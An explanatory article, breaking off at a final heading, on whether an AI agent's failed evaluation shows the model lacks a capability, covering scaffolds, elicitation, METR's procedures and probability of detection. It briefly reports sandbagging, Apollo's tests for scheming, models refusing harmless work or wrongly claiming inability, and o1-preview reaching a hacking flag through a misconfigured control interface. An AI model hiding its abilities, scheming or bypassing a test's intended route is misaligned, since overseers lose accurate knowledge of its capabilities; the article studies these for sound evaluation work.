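# Whether an AI agent's failure in an evaluation shows that the model lacks the capability

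## What an agent evaluation measures and why an agent can fail

A language model is a program that responds to text with text. By itself, it keeps no memory between calls and cannot act on anything outside the exchange. An AI agent is a language model that another program runs in a loop, so the model can choose an action, use a tool such as a command line, receive the result and choose again. Developers, governments and independent testers run agent evaluations to learn what agents can do. Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describe these evaluations as testing whether a model can use tools over many turns of feedback to solve complex problems, such as debugging software.

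The scaffold, which many sources call the harness, is the program around the model, together with its prompts, tools and memory. A US government notice in the Federal Register (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus the scaffolding software that equips it with tools. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) also treats an agent as a system of two parts. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, writes in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model working together. The score therefore measures their combined performance, although people usually want to know about the model.

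### One run, from prompt to score

In a hypothetical evaluation, an online shop's software sometimes charges a customer twice, and an agent must find the fault in the code and repair it without breaking anything else. The evaluators give the agent a scaffold with a command line, a file editor and little else. They run the agent ten times, with a limit of 2 million tokens per run, and it fails every time.

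At the start of each run, before the model writes anything, the evaluators' software prepares a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent's commands cannot affect other systems, and copies the shop's code into it. The scaffold then sends the model a prompt that describes the task and the available actions. Instructions can also come from the company that provides the model. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that having several sources of instructions can make it hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent received.

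The scaffold runs the model in a loop. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, describe an early version, which the testing organisation METR built on the models GPT-4 and Claude. At each step the model writes an action, sometimes after writing out some reasoning. The scaffold parses that text, executes the action on a virtual machine, and adds the reasoning, the action and the result to the end of the prompt. In the shop case the model might list the files, read the payment module, run the existing tests, change ten lines and run the tests again. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and this limit is called its context window. When the history grew past that limit, the simplest of METR's scaffolds dropped the earliest actions, so in a long run the model could lose what it had found at the start.

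Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and a token budget caps how many of them a run may use. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), checks this limit at every call to the model and by default counts all tokens, not only the ones the model writes, according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*. Because the model rereads the history at every step, later steps use more tokens than early ones. Suppose each step of the shop task adds 5,000 tokens to the history. Step *n* then uses about 5,000*n* tokens, the first *n* steps together use about 2,500*n*(*n* + 1), and an agent with a budget of 2 million tokens reaches the limit at its 28th step.

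The run ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on tokens, steps, time or cost. A scorer then judges the result. Anthropic's guide distinguishes what an agent writes from the state it leaves behind. An agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Likewise, the scorer in the shop case runs hidden tests on the code and does not use the agent's closing message. The transcript, or log, is the full record of what the agent received, wrote and did. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports 6,390 runs, ten for each pairing of task and model, and many of their transcripts are longer than 10,000 words.

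Evaluators repeat runs because the same setup can give different results. Wiedmann and colleagues found substantial variation between runs of an unchanged configuration. Ten failures are stronger evidence of a missing capability than one failure, but an agent that succeeds in one run out of five would still fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). The calculation assumes that runs are independent, but Anthropic warns that runs are not independent when they hit the same limitation of the environment, such as too little memory. If an error in the shop's hidden tests causes all ten failures, they are no stronger evidence than one.

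### "The agent failed" and "the model cannot do this"

The evaluators can report the ten failures with confidence. The sentence that readers tend to take away is a different one.

| | "The agent failed" | "The model cannot do this" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One model in one scaffold, with one prompt and 2 million tokens per run | The model, in any setup that someone might reasonably give it |
| Runs covered | Ten runs that have ended | Runs that nobody has tried |
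| What would refute it | An error in the records or the scoring | One genuine success in another setup |

The right-hand sentence is an inability claim. A careful one states limits on effort, tools and budget, because without them nobody could say which future success would count against it. Kinniment and colleagues, whose agents completed only the easiest of twelve tasks, made only the kind of claim in the left-hand column. They wrote that their results measured the specific agents they had built and put no upper bound on the risk from the underlying models.

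### What can cause the failure

The model may lack the skill. For example, it may be unable to work out how two payment requests overlap in time, however the prompt is worded. METR (2024) gives similar cases in its example guidelines for drawing out a model's capabilities, in which a model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept or struggles to use information from earlier in the run.

An agent may fail because its prompt or tools were poor. METR mentions a bug in the agent's code that cuts off the task instructions, and a prompt that describes the wrong syntax for a tool. A scaffold can also work as intended but lack something the task needs. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a long task that a model never finishes in a simple harness, but may finish once the harness keeps track of earlier progress and retries failed actions.

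The agent may have run out of budget while close to a repair. One agent in METR's list checks every step so carefully that it uses up its tokens before finishing. Evaluators can also set the wrong limit.

A model may fail a task because it refused or gave up. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and a model can mistake a harmless request for a harmful one. METR also describes models that wrongly say they cannot use the internet, complete part of a task and suggest that someone else do the rest, or stop with plenty of budget left. Scorers record all of these as failures. Kinniment and colleagues wanted to measure ability rather than willingness, so when the model wrote "I cannot complete this task", their human overseers replaced that sentence with one that announced a plan. The model usually then continued working.

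The task or the scorer may be broken. Anthropic describes tasks that ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests look for it at one particular path. It also describes a scorer that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Anthropic considers zero successes in many attempts (its example is 100) by the most advanced models to be most often a sign of a broken task. This is a rule of thumb from engineering practice, and ten runs are far fewer than 100, but it is a good reason to inspect the shop's hidden tests early. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution that passes every check. If a human engineer's repair passes the hidden tests, the task is at least solvable.

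Finally, the model may have held back; researchers call deliberate underperformance in an evaluation sandbagging.

These causes can act together. A poor search tool may force the agent to read whole files and use up its budget, but a more skilled model might have needed fewer files. It is then not obvious whether the tool, the budget or the model caused the failure. METR's guidelines sort failures into spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs, according to how readily evaluators could fix them, though METR based the sorting on experience and had not confirmed it by experiment.

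### How far a cause reaches

Researchers who use language models for other purposes face the same problem. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, write for political and social scientists, who use models to classify texts or to simulate survey respondents, among other things. They distinguish four root causes of failure, each with its own remedy:

- The task is beyond any language model. The researcher needs another kind of tool, at least until new AI tools appear.
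- The task is beyond this particular model. A model may translate badly into a language that hardly occurs in its training text, and the researcher should try models of other sizes and families.
- The model has the capacity, but alignment training interferes. This is the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. Some models refuse a task because the prompt contains a racial stereotype, even one that has no bearing on the task. A different prompt, another company's model or further training may help.
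- The model has the capacity, but the researcher's prompting does not draw it out. The remedy is more work on the prompt, and a wording that suits one model often does not suit another.

Argyle and colleagues also state that a single success is enough to demonstrate a potential capacity, but a single failure is not enough to support sweeping claims that the capacity is missing. They warn against overinterpretation, which is mistaking a low-level failure for a high-level one, such as concluding from the ten failed runs that AI agents cannot repair payment software. They also warn against underinterpretation, which is mistaking a high-level failure for a low-level one, such as spending months rewriting the prompt for a model that will never manage the task. On their account, anyone who asserts a general incapacity must convincingly rule out the other explanations for the failure.

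The scheme needs to be broadened somewhat to cover agents. Its fourth cause has to include the scaffold and the token budget as well as the prompt. A broken scorer fits none of the causes, because the agent may have repaired the fault. Trying other models is sensible but can leave the matter open. If five more models fail the shop task, the result is equally consistent with a limit of all current models and with a faulty hidden test.

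### Elicitation

Elicitation is the effort that evaluators spend, after a model's training, on drawing out the best performance it can give. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers prompts, tools, scaffolds and the choice among several answers; METR's guidelines add fine-tuning. In the shop case the methods might look like this:

- Prompting: the evaluators add an instruction to reproduce the double charge before changing any code.
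- Tools: they give the agent a debugger, which pauses the shop's program and shows the values it is working with.
- Scaffold: they have the scaffold replace the first twenty steps with a short summary, so that the history stays within the context window. The standard agent in Inspect handles overflowing histories too, and UK AISI has also built it to urge the model to continue.
- Several attempts: the agent writes five repairs in separate copies of the code and submits the one that does best on the shop's own tests. It must not choose by the hidden tests, which would give the answer away.
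- Fine-tuning: they train the model further, on transcripts of successful repairs to other programs. Argyle and colleagues call this the most resource-intensive of their remedies and note that it sometimes damages other abilities.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance evaluators measured and the performance more elicitation would reach. Under-elicitation means testing with too little elicitation for the claim being made, so the right amount depends on the claim. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network whose members include the UK, the US and the European Union, illustrates this with prompts. Evaluators who want to know how well one specific prompt works across models should hold it constant. If they want to know what a model is capable of, testing it with a prompt that suits it badly tells them little.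 The basic scaffold in the shop case could be adequate for ranking several models under equal conditions but too weak to support a claim that any of them is unable to do the task.

More effort does not always make a test better. NAAIMES tells evaluators to tune their prompts and settings on different items from those they use for the final result, and calls the failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. If the evaluators reword the shop prompt until the agent repairs this one fault, they learn that it can repair this fault with that prompt, but not much about other faults. Help can also give the agent the answer. Wiedmann and colleagues gave their agents anything from the task description alone to a full recipe for the specific task, and an agent that succeeds with the recipe has shown mainly that it can follow one. Advising the agent to reproduce the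 fault first still leaves it the work, whereas naming the faulty line in the payment module does the hardest part for it.

### Decisions that rest on a failed test

Kirgis and colleagues observe that benchmark scores shape decisions about release, funding and deployment. In its example protocol for testing models, METR (2024) recommends different levels of protective measures depending on the score. When the capability being tested is dangerous, a failure is reassuring. Suppose an agent fails ten times out of ten to break into a company's network, and the developer therefore releases the model with light safeguards. That decision is sound if the model lacks the skill, but if the scaffold was too basic or the budget too small, a user with a better scaffold or more money may succeed after release. METR notes in its guidelines that users of a widely deployed model may try many approaches, and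 that someone who steals a model, or downloads one that its developer has published, can also fine-tune it.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss every failure as poor elicitation. A developer that did this would keep restricting models that cannot do the harm in question and keep paying for tests whose results could never change its decision.

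## The view that a failure shows only a lower bound

The most cautious view is that a failure leaves the model's limits unknown. The model can do at least what someone has seen it do, so its successes set a lower bound on its capability, but its failures do not set an upper bound. On this view, the shop's evaluators can report that their agent failed ten times, but they cannot conclude that the model is unable to make the repair.

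### Why success and failure carry different weight

The argument starts from the form of the two claims. A setup is a combination of prompt, tools, scaffold and budget, and *S* is the set of all setups within some stated limits.

- Capability: with at least one setup in *S*, the model succeeds.
- Inability: with every setup in *S*, the model fails.

One success is enough to establish the capability claim, but to establish inability by testing alone, evaluators would have to try every setup in *S*. Suppose the shop's evaluators have ten versions of the prompt, five sets of tools, four scaffolds and three token budgets, which makes 600 possible setups. They ran the agent ten times in one of them. Even if they tried all 600, other wordings of the prompt would remain untested, and nobody can list every possible wording in advance. So no finite set of failures rules out the possibility that an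 untried prompt or scaffold would work.

A success is evidence of a skill only if the model used that skill to succeed. OpenAI's (2024) system card for its o1 models, a report on the developer's tests of them, describes a hacking challenge in which o1-preview had to break into a program and recover a hidden string of text, the flag. Because of a bug, the program's container, the isolated environment it was meant to run in, never started. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that a configuration error had left open, and used it to start a new copy of the container with a command that printed the flag. A scorer that checks only for the flag would record a success, although the model never exploited the weakness that the challenge was about. The run is good evidence of skill in system administration but no evidence of the skill under test.

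Bowman (2023) notes in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that one correct performance is not strong evidence of a general ability, especially if someone picked it for a demonstration, because models can memorise particular examples or strategies. A genuine success therefore proves only that the model can do this task, in this setup, at least sometimes, and the asymmetry between success and failure holds in that narrow form.

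### Failures that a few words reversed

The logical point matters more if untried setups sometimes work, and Bowman's survey gives reasons to think that they do. He states that a model's failure at a task in one setting is not reliable evidence that it lacks the skill or knowledge. Models often fail at a task as first worded, then do it correctly after a slight rewording. Once someone has found a suitable prompt, the model often performs well consistently across different instances of the task, which makes luck an unlikely explanation for the improvement.

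Bowman's clearest example is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The instruction to "think step by step" can alone make a model do well on entire categories of mathematical and reasoning problems that it would otherwise fail. Researchers did not discover that OpenAI's GPT-3 could reason this way until several months after the public had gained broad access to it. Anyone who tested GPT-3 on such problems with an ordinary prompt before then would have recorded failures at something the model could already do. Bowman concludes that no known evaluation or analysis can rule out surprises of this kind.

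Developers have since built this discovery into their models. OpenAI, for example, trains the o1 models to reason before they answer, so evaluators no longer need to find the right phrase. The episode still shows that a large gain can go unnoticed for months in a widely used model, but it doesn't show how often gains of that size remain undiscovered.

### METR's tests of the o1 models

METR had the same difficulty in 2024, when it tested the ability of o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini to act autonomously. It received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August, o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September. Its evaluation ended on 9 September, so it had about six days with o1-preview itself.

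In METR's basic scaffold, both o1 models seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback, and o1-preview scored below models that were already public. METR also noticed that they seemed better than public models at writing code in a single step, making sensible plans and suggesting corrections, so it adapted the scaffold to these strengths. In the adapted scaffold, the o1 models advised other models, and the agents chose among several options at each step. These agents performed about as well as the best public model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did in METR's standard scaffold.

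The adaptations had smaller and mixed effects on other models, which suggests that the basic scaffold had limited o1-preview in particular. Some of the new agents combined an o1 model with another model, so the gain is not due to o1 alone. METR also gave the adapted o1-preview agent seven difficult AI research and development tasks, and it made non-trivial progress on two. It performed somewhat worse than the best public model, though problems with access speed made the comparison imprecise.

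METR concluded that the models did not outperform the best public model it had evaluated, but that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". According to OpenAI's system card, METR's reasons were that the models' reasoning and planning looked strong, that a small amount of work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and that many of the remaining failures were potentially fixable. METR thought only a small proportion of o1-preview's failures reflected fundamental limits of the model. It expected more computation during the runs, or a little fine-tuning, to produce better results.

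The gain from the scaffold is the strongest of these reasons. METR's access ended before it could see where the score would level off. If the changes had left the score the same, METR would have had some reason to think that score was near the model's limit.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, was similarly cautious after examining whether the same models could scheme, which it defines as gaming their oversight to achieve a goal. Its team believed that o1-preview could not scheme in ways that lead to catastrophic harm, but called this a subjective belief and said that current evaluations could not definitively rule out such scheming. Apollo had used basic agents and modest elicitation for its agent tasks.

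METR's *Evaluation reports* lists ten more reports between then and November 2025, including one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 dated 31 January 2025. In the last of the ten, METR gives an upper bound and explains what it depends on.

### What an upper bound has to assume

In the November 2025 report, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. This means the agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human that long. METR then projected the trend in OpenAI's models and put the upper bound for the following six months below 20 hours, which it considered too low for the catastrophic risks it was studying. It treats such benchmark figures as rough upper bounds on real-world capability because agents have rarely performed as well in real settings as on benchmarks.

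METR looked for signs that it had underestimated the model. Two alternative scaffolds appeared to do worse than its own, although METR could not run them on exactly the same tasks. It also read many failed runs of an earlier version of the model and found several tasks that were broken or ambiguous. Excluding seven problematic tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, a small change compared with the width of the interval.

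METR also relied on assumptions that its own tests could not establish. OpenAI told METR that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically, that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting the core results. METR assumed these statements were true without independently verifying them. It also could not rule out a break in the trend, for example through an algorithmic breakthrough.

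Any claim of safety that rests on failed tests needs assumptions of this sort. A developer typically begins by describing how a future model might cause harm. It works out which lesser abilities would appear before the dangerous one, designs tasks that test for them, and tries to get the model to do those tasks. If the model succeeds, the developer stops development or release until it has sufficient precautions in place. If the model fails, carrying on is safe only under certain conditions:

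- The developer has thought of the threats that matter.
- The lesser abilities really do appear first, and early enough for the next round of tests to catch them.
- A model with those abilities would pass the tasks.
- The evaluators' elicitation was adequate.

The assumption that elicitation was adequate is especially hard to justify. An outside expert can read a list of threats and point out one that is missing, but an under-elicited model and an incapable one can both score zero. Evaluators can describe how hard they tried, but to justify the assumption they would also have to know how much effort would have been enough.

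Sorting the failures, as METR's guidelines recommend, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. METR notes that even a "real" failure may come from a limit of the model or from an insufficiently sophisticated scaffold, where the ideal tools would take a lot of work to identify or build. Evaluators can therefore fix every bug and every refusal and still not know which of the two caused a failure.

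### Failures as evidence

The argument so far supports the claim that failures never prove inability, but not the stronger claim that they provide no evidence of it. A failure is evidence against a capability whenever a model with the capability would have been less likely to fail than a model without it.

Suppose the shop's evaluators improve the prompt, tools and scaffold, and confirm that the hidden tests work and that the agent can repair easier faults in the same scaffold. The agent then fails a hundred times. These failures are a good reason to think that the model lacks the skill, though not proof, because a model that had it would probably have succeeded at least once under these conditions. Now suppose that a bug in the scaffold had cut off the task description. Even a highly skilled model would have failed, so a hundred failures would be no evidence that the model lacks the skill.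 The two cases differ in how likely a model with the skill would be to fail every time, and the view that documented effort can support an inability claim builds on this probability.

Bowman himself gives negative results some weight, though he writes that positive results on well-designed measures are much more reliable. He points to sound studies in which models failed at fairly simple language and reasoning tasks even though the researchers had made good-faith attempts to draw out good behaviour. In some areas, such as negation, he thought models showed what appeared to be systematic weaknesses. Those examples are from 2023 and are weak evidence about current models, but the reasoning does not depend on them.

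METR's time-horizon estimates also support the conclusion that failures carry information about a model's ability, because the estimates become less certain when failures are scarce. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports that its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and that they are worse for models such as Claude Opus 4.5 because the benchmark is beginning to saturate. A benchmark saturates when agents succeed at nearly all of its tasks. With few failures, it is harder to tell where a model's ability ends, so the upper end of the estimate becomes less certain.

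### How much of the space have evaluators searched?

People who hold the lower-bound view can grant that a failure would be strong evidence if evaluators had searched most of the plausible setups, but they reasonably point out that evaluators seldom know how much they have searched. A hundred runs in one scaffold show how that scaffold performs but give almost no information about one that someone will write next month. An evaluation report can also look equally thorough whether the evaluators stopped just before finding a large improvement or long after finding the last one.

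In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare that they do not know of any easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Such a declaration describes only what the evaluators know. GPT-3's evaluators could honestly have signed one before anyone discovered chain-of-thought reasoning. METR therefore recommends checking the declarations afterwards, ideally by having another team try to improve the performance significantly. If many evaluators did this, researchers would learn how often a second team overturns a negative result, which would be a much better guide to trusting such results than any evaluator's confidence.

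An informal comment in the online discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* describes two possibilities. In the first, the effect of elicitation follows reliable trends. Better scaffolds bring diminishing returns, and people rarely find a new scaffold that doubles the performance of a model that others have already tested well. Evaluators could then estimate how much they had missed and add a margin. In the second, nobody can model the effect of elicitation reliably, so a margin would be a guess. The comment, which also appears under the title *Development and interpretation of evals is complicated*, stresses that nobody knows which possibility is true. It offers no data, but the reply depends on the answer.

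Changing the scaffold had different effects in METR's evaluations of two OpenAI models. With o1-preview, a model trained in a new way, a small amount of work on the scaffold changed the result considerably. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR regarded as an incremental improvement on a model it had already studied, two other scaffolds brought no gain. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, and METR tried only two other scaffolds on the second model, but the results fit the idea that the lower-bound view is strongest for a new kind of model, which evaluators have not yet learned to use, and weaker for the latest model in a familiar series.

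### Release decisions

If failures set no upper bound on what a model can do, a developer cannot justify light safeguards by failed tests alone. It has to consider what would happen if the model had the capability, and put in place protections that would hold in that case. It also has to keep testing after release, because each new scaffold or prompting method could let the model succeed where it failed before.

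Under this view, evaluations are still clearly useful for early warning. The paper *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues for testing agents on long, complex, real-world tasks because benchmark scores mix the capability being measured with artifacts of the test environment. It claims that, among other benefits, such tests can give institutions early warning and time to prepare. A single success is enough for such a warning, and institutions can act on it without knowing the model's limits.

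Developers also use evaluations to justify releasing models. Under its 2024 rules, OpenAI could deploy a model only if it rated the risk, after safeguards, as medium or lower. From its own evaluations, it rated o1-preview and o1-mini as medium risk overall and low for autonomy. OpenAI's system card and METR's report on o1-preview are both dated 12 September 2024. A low autonomy rating is a judgement about what a model cannot do, and METR, with less time and outside access, had said it could not make that judgement with confidence.

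The version evaluators test may also differ from the one users receive. In OpenAI's hacking tests, a near-final version of o1-preview solved 26.7% of high-school-level challenges when it had 12 attempts at each, and the final version solved 43.0%. On professional-level challenges, the figure rose from 2.5% to 7.3%. OpenAI judged that neither result reached its threshold for medium risk, so the difference did not change the decision. It could have changed the decision if the results had been closer to the threshold, so evaluators have a reason to leave a margin even when the elicitation was good.

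Applied strictly, this view means that no test could ever show that a model lacks a capability, because there is always another setup to try. A developer would have to treat even a small model that can barely write a working program as possibly able to break into a bank, just like the most advanced model. Anyone who releases a model therefore cannot be following the view this strictly. Evaluators would also have no reason to improve their scaffolds in the hope of a more convincing negative result, because a failure after the most thorough search would be no stronger evidence than a failure after the most careless one.

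A milder version avoids these consequences by treating the asymmetry as a matter of burden of proof. Anyone who wants to rely on a failure must show that a capable model would probably have succeeded in the test. Until they do, the result is only a record of what one agent did. A negative result can still count, but its weight depends on the quality of the search.

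## The view that enough documented effort can support a claim of inability

Some evaluators think they can meet the burden of proof for claiming that a model lacks a capability. They argue that a failure is stronger evidence of inability the more likely the test was to reveal the capability if the model had it. If they can show that this likelihood was high, they can reasonably claim inability, although the claim remains a judgement of probability.

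### How far a failure should lower the probability

Every test has a detection probability, *d*: the chance that it would show the capability if the model had it. Let *p* be the probability that the evaluators assign to the capability before the test, and assume that a model without the capability always fails. A failure then has two possible explanations. Either the model has the capability and the test missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*), or the model lacks the capability, which has probability 1 − *p*. Together these make 1 − *pd*. The probability that a model has the capability despite failing is therefore:

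*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose the shop's evaluators think there is a 50% chance that the model can make the repair, so *p* = 0.5. Out of 1,000 such models, 500 would have the skill. If *d*, the chance that a skilled model passes, is 0.5, then 250 skilled models fail along with all 500 unskilled ones, so 250 of the 750 failing models (33%) can make the repair. If *d* is 0.95, only 25 skilled models fail, which is 25 out of 525, or about 5%. If a bug hides the task description, *d* is 0, every model fails, and the probability that a failing model has the skill stays at 50%.

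| Probability before the test | After a failure, *d* = 0.5 | After a failure, *d* = 0.95 | After a failure, *d* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 33% | 5% | 1% |
| 90% | 82% | 31% | 8% |

When a model fails a weak test of a capability it was unlikely to have, the remaining probability that it has the capability is about 5%, roughly the same as when it fails a strong test of a capability it was as likely as not to have. Two people who agree about the quality of a test can therefore draw different conclusions from it if they start from different values of *p*.

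A model can occasionally pass without the skill being tested, as o1-preview did when it found the misconfigured control interface. If such passes are rare, they hardly change the failure figures.

### Why similar attempts add little

Evaluators might try to raise *d* by repeating the attempt. Suppose a skilled model has a 40% chance of showing the skill in one attempt at the shop task. If five attempts were independent, it would fail all of them with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Starting from *p* = 0.5, the evaluators would put the probability that the model has the skill at 7% after five failures.

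But suppose the 40% is the product of two probabilities. There is an 80% chance that the scaffold allows a skilled model to make the repair at all, and if it does, each attempt has a 50% chance of success. All five attempts use the same scaffold, so the chance that a skilled model succeeds at least once is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 78%. The probability that the model has the skill after five failures is then 18%, more than twice the first answer. Even a thousand failed attempts could not bring it below about 17%, because they all share the same 20% risk of a bad scaffold.

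One team's elicitation attempts tend to share flaws of this kind. Ten rewordings of a prompt all use the same tools and budget, and all rest on the same people's assumptions. A different team's scaffold, built from scratch, may raise *d* more than another hundred runs in the old one would.

### Positive controls

Evaluators can check a test with a positive control, which means running it on a model they already know has the capability. In the shop case, they could use a model that has repaired the same kind of fault in other companies' code. If it makes the repair in nine runs out of ten, the scaffold, the budget and the hidden tests at least allow a skilled model to pass, and 0.9 is a first estimate of *d* for a single run. If it fails every time, the original ten failures are almost no evidence of inability.

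A low score cannot support a claim of inability on its own, because a broken test also produces low scores. *Auditing Discovery Claims* (2026) proposes an audit for claims that an AI system has acquired a capability, and it attributes the audit's ability to discriminate to the positive control, not to the low score the audit measured.

The control has to resemble the model under test. o1-preview scored below public models in METR's basic scaffold until METR adapted the scaffold to it. A control run with one of those public models would have gone well and wrongly suggested that the scaffold was good enough for o1-preview. A human engineer's repair is an even more limited control because it does not test the scaffold.

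### METR's procedure, step by step

In its 2024 elicitation guidelines, METR attempts to turn "we tried hard" into a procedure that others can check. The goal is to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation, without requiring evaluators to do all of that work.

For basic elicitation, the evaluators fine-tune the model at least enough to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal by itself. They give it the best scaffold available, which must at least let it reason in writing, use a command line and manage tasks that exceed its context window. If they have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use the one that performs best. A new model that handles these basics noticeably worse than its predecessors is not yet ready for the test.

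**Work on a development set.** The evaluators practise on one set of tasks and keep another, the test set, for the final measurement. They run the agent on the development set, find the main causes of failure, fix what they can and repeat. METR's three categories determine how they treat each failure:

| Category | Meaning | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Easy to fix, unrelated to underlying ability, and the same fix works for almost all tasks | The agent submits an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left; the model does not know the current date | Fix every case, including on the test set |
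| Real | No obvious fix, and unclear whether the model could easily learn the skill | The model forgets its goal; it makes errors in logic that it cannot hand over to code | Make a good-faith effort on the development set, then let test failures stand |
| Tradeoff | Easy to fix for this task, but the fix may do harm on others | The model's summary of earlier steps leaves out something important, or is so long that it fills the context window | Either fix on the test set too, or fix on the development set and let remaining test failures stand |

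Whether a failure is real or spurious often depends on whether the errors have a pattern. If a model always underestimates how hard tasks are, the problem is spurious, because a little training or a line in the prompt could correct it. Misjudging how many tokens an approach will use, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, is a real problem. METR also expects an attentive person without expertise in the subject to be able to spot and correct a spurious failure of behaviour.

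The evaluators must first fix or work around every spurious failure on the development set. They may then stop improving the agent when they have addressed all major types of failure, or when they have addressed the five most important causes and new types keep appearing. The second condition lets them stop while the score is still rising, so the rule limits the work without guaranteeing that the agent is near its best.

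The evaluators now run the agent on the held-out test set. When they find a spurious failure, they may fix it and rerun the task, patch it and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. Suppose the shop agent refuses in two of its ten runs because it mistakes the repair for payment fraud. The evaluators may count both runs as successes, even though nobody has seen the agent complete the repair in them. This can overstate the agent's ability, but overestimating a dangerous capability is safer than underestimating it. If the score falls significantly after evaluators exclude or repeat runs, METR treats this as a warning sign that they may be gaming the test.

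If the agent does much better on the development set than on the test set, the evaluators may have fitted it too closely to the practice tasks. If it fails even relatively easy tasks, the elicitation may be poor. A third party can read the transcripts to check that every failed run has an explanation in a category the rules allow. METR also recommends applying the whole procedure to a reference model such as GPT-4, as a form of positive control, to see whether the score is reasonable.

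The evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough to cover further elicitation, scaling and time. METR interprets the first declaration narrowly, to mean only that no known approach would predictably bring a large gain. The evaluators need not rule out that another team might try 100 strategies and find such a gain within a week.

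**The later check.** Besides having another team try to improve the result, METR recommends comparing the projected capabilities with what agents actually achieve later.

METR had not run a full evaluation with this method when it published the guidelines, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It planned to specify an expected score for the reference model after a full trial, but the guidelines still do not include one. In later work, METR has used parts of the procedure but has not tested its expectations about the three categories.

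METR now treats test scores as one kind of evidence among several. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* calls for evidence from inside AI companies about incidents involving their own agents, whether those agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much automation speeds up research. METR still evaluates individual models, most recently Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

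### Whose efforts the evaluators have to match

A developer may be able to judge whether a release is safe without trying every setup, which the lower-bound view rightly treats as impossible. It needs a threat model, which describes who might misuse the model, how, and with what skill and resources. The setups that matter are the ones those people could find or build.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a red team that stands in for the users the developer worries about and tries to get dangerous performance out of the model. The team's best result is an upper bound on what those users could achieve only if the team is at least as capable as they are. In the paper's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and are probably more skilled individually, so if the contractors fail,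 the terrorists would probably fail too.

The same 100 contractors are not more competent than the whole community that modifies open models. Redwood Research answers that when this community publishes a better scaffold, the red team can read about it as easily as the terrorists can. This works for methods that exist at the time of the test, but the contractors cannot use a method published the following year.

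A developer can account for better testing methods by forecasting improvements or by repeating the tests as methods advance. Repeating the tests helps as long as the model stays secure on the developer's servers, because the developer can restrict it if a new scaffold changes the result. Once the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), other people have copies that the developer cannot withdraw. A red team's failure therefore justifies more confidence in a hosted model than in an open one, even if the tests were identical.

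The argument also depends on an honest comparison of the evaluators' labour and skill with those of the model's users. If one evaluator fails in an afternoon, that is weak evidence that a criminal group would fail after months of work. And if the worry is that the model might hide its abilities, matching the users' effort is not enough.

### Safety margins

Evaluators who expect to have missed something can leave a margin between the measured score and the level they consider dangerous. In its companion protocol, also from 2024, METR recommends measuring a model's performance, raising the score to account for gains from further elicitation or training, and comparing the adjusted score with the threshold. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete tasks that take a person eight hours, and expects better elicitation to triple the measured task length at most. If the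 model is measured at two hours, the adjusted figure is six, which is below the threshold, but a measurement of three hours would be adjusted to nine and exceed it.

The protocol has a separate rule for chance variation between runs. If a safety argument requires 95% confidence that the score is below a threshold, and the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold, the evaluators either rerun all the tasks until the interval lies below the threshold, with a correction for stopping early, or treat the model as above the threshold. More runs narrow the interval, but a score from a poor scaffold can still understate what the model can do, so evaluators also need the margin for elicitation.

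METR offered only one firm figure for the size of the allowance for further elicitation, and called it very conservative. If the protocol gave a score below one hour, METR thought it unlikely that using or releasing the model, or scaling it up as much as fourfold, would bring more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. That bound is of little use for current models because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already passed one hour in 2025, although METR calculated its time horizon by a different method. A larger allowance needs evidence about how much performance further elicitation usually adds.

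### Inability safety cases

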